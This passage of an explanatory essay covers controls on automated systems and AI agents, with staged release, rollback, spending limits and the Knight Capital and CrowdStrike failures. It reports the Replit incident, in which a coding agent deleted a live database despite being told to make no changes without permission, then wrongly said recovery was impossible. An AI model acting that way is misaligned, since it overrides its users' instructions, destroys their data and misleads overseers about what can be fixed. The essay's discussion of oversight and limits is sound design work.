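The method works much less well for rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 100,000, a one-day trial with 10,000 orders has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. Even if none of the 10,000 orders goes wrong, the fault rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent under the rule for clean samples. After full release, that rate could mean 300 bad orders a day.

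Short trials also miss faults that take time to appear. If a change breaks subscriptions when they renew after 30 days, a one-day trial will not reveal the fault, and the company will release the change to everyone. The first 1 percent of customers will run into the fault only a day before the others start to. To find it in the trial, the company would have to wait 30 days, during which its agents, at full speed, would make about 43,000 more changes.

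Some harm can't be undone, even if a change goes to only a few users at first. If the change publishes customers' home addresses, releasing it to 1 percent of a million customers still exposes 10,000 people. If it leaks a password that protects the whole database, releasing it to 1 percent of users can do as much harm as releasing it to all of them.

Without a volume limit, 88 faults get through each week. Suppose staged release cuts the harm from half of them by 99 percent but does not reduce the harm from the other half, which are rare, slow or irreversible. Total harm then falls by only about half, and nearly all the remaining harm comes from the second half. Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on changes that could contain such faults, and leave the obvious ones to the monitoring program.

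Staged release would have worked well for the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, because the crashes began almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 percent of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. Rollback was much less effective. The company withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly to receive a corrected version, so people had to repair them by hand.

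### The agent that deleted a database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but Lemkin reported on social media at the time that it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives.

Lemkin's instruction told the agent what to do but did not restrict its permissions, so the agent could still delete everything in the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible. Replit then began automatically separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones.

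Another control, rollback, did work. Lemkin tried it and recovered the data, despite messages from the agent that this was impossible. If the agent had also had permission to delete the backups, the mistake could have been permanent.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Automated trading has relied on limits like these for longer than AI agents have, because nobody can review orders as fast as computers send them. In 2012, faulty code at Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The firm had some of these limits, but they didn't stop the orders.

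*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight had written new code for its router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no second technician checked. That server still had old, unused code, which certain new orders activated. The old code couldn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

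Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, according to Advisor.ca. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Once trading began, staff searched for the cause while the router kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse because those servers then started running the old code too. An automatic rollback to the old code would have done the same damage faster.

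Knight traded 397 million shares. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's risk-monitoring tool wasn't linked to order entry, so orders continued after the firm passed its limits. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about one second. A program that blocked orders at that point could have prevented nearly all the loss.

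### Limits that act before a trade

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, in its first case under a 2010 regulation called the market access rule. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The SEC's notice on the government website govinfo adds that the controls must also:

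- block orders that appear to be mistakes
- let only authorised people use the trading systems
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

Limits on the total are essential because each order can look harmless. Knight's four million orders totaled 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares per order, which is a normal size. A program that checked only the size of each order would have let them all through.

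The position of the control matters too. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls immediately before its orders reached the market. A check before the router can't catch a fault that makes the router multiply orders. Similarly, limiting what a company's agents request won't protect the company if its payment system has no limit of its own and repeats a request 1,000 times.

The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control to halt a system that behaved abnormally, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Halting the router would have stopped new orders, but people would still have had to sell the unwanted shares.

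### What people still do

A broker's staff don't approve each order, but they have to decide how much the system may risk. SEC staff say that choosing a threshold requires "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. A threshold of $10 billion would have been too high to stop Knight's orders, while one of $1 million might interrupt a large broker's ordinary trading every day.

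People must also keep the limits in force. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, describes firms that left certain types of orders out of their controls or set unreasonable thresholds. FINRA also found firms with no procedures for changing a threshold during the day. Without them, a trader who reaches a limit can raise it. FINRA expects someone to approve the change, record the reason and make sure that a temporary increase ends.

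Brokers must review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule, according to another summary on Mondaq. This review is manageable because there are far fewer limits than orders. A person who spent an hour on each of 50 limits would need little more than a week. But the certification can become a formality too, so the firm should also test the limits, for example by sending a burst of faulty orders to a copy of the system that isn't connected to the market.

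The software company could divide the work in the same way. Its reviewers would decide how much agents may spend, which data they may delete and what error rate should stop a release. They would then test those controls and investigate whenever one took effect.

### When a company shouldn't automate

Limits can fail, and some systems have no safe way to stop. Bainbridge thought an industrial process should shut down automatically if that was simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. She also warned that automatic controls can hide a failure by compensating for it until it is too late to recover. AI agents that repair one another's mistakes could hide failures in the same way. If repairs rose from 50 a week to 500 while customers still saw few errors, a halt triggered only by the errors customers see would come too late, so the company should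 also monitor the number of repairs.

In Bainbridge's view, a process "should not be built" if a failure would develop within seconds, no automatic control could handle it, and its consequences would be unacceptable.

If an AI agent can make irreversible bank transfers of any size, one bad transfer could bankrupt the company using it. The company might make the risk acceptable by limiting the total amount the agent can transfer or by holding each transfer for a day so that someone can cancel it. If it can do neither, it shouldn't let the agent make transfers. The agent could still prepare them for a person to check and send, provided the company never gives that person more than they have time to check.
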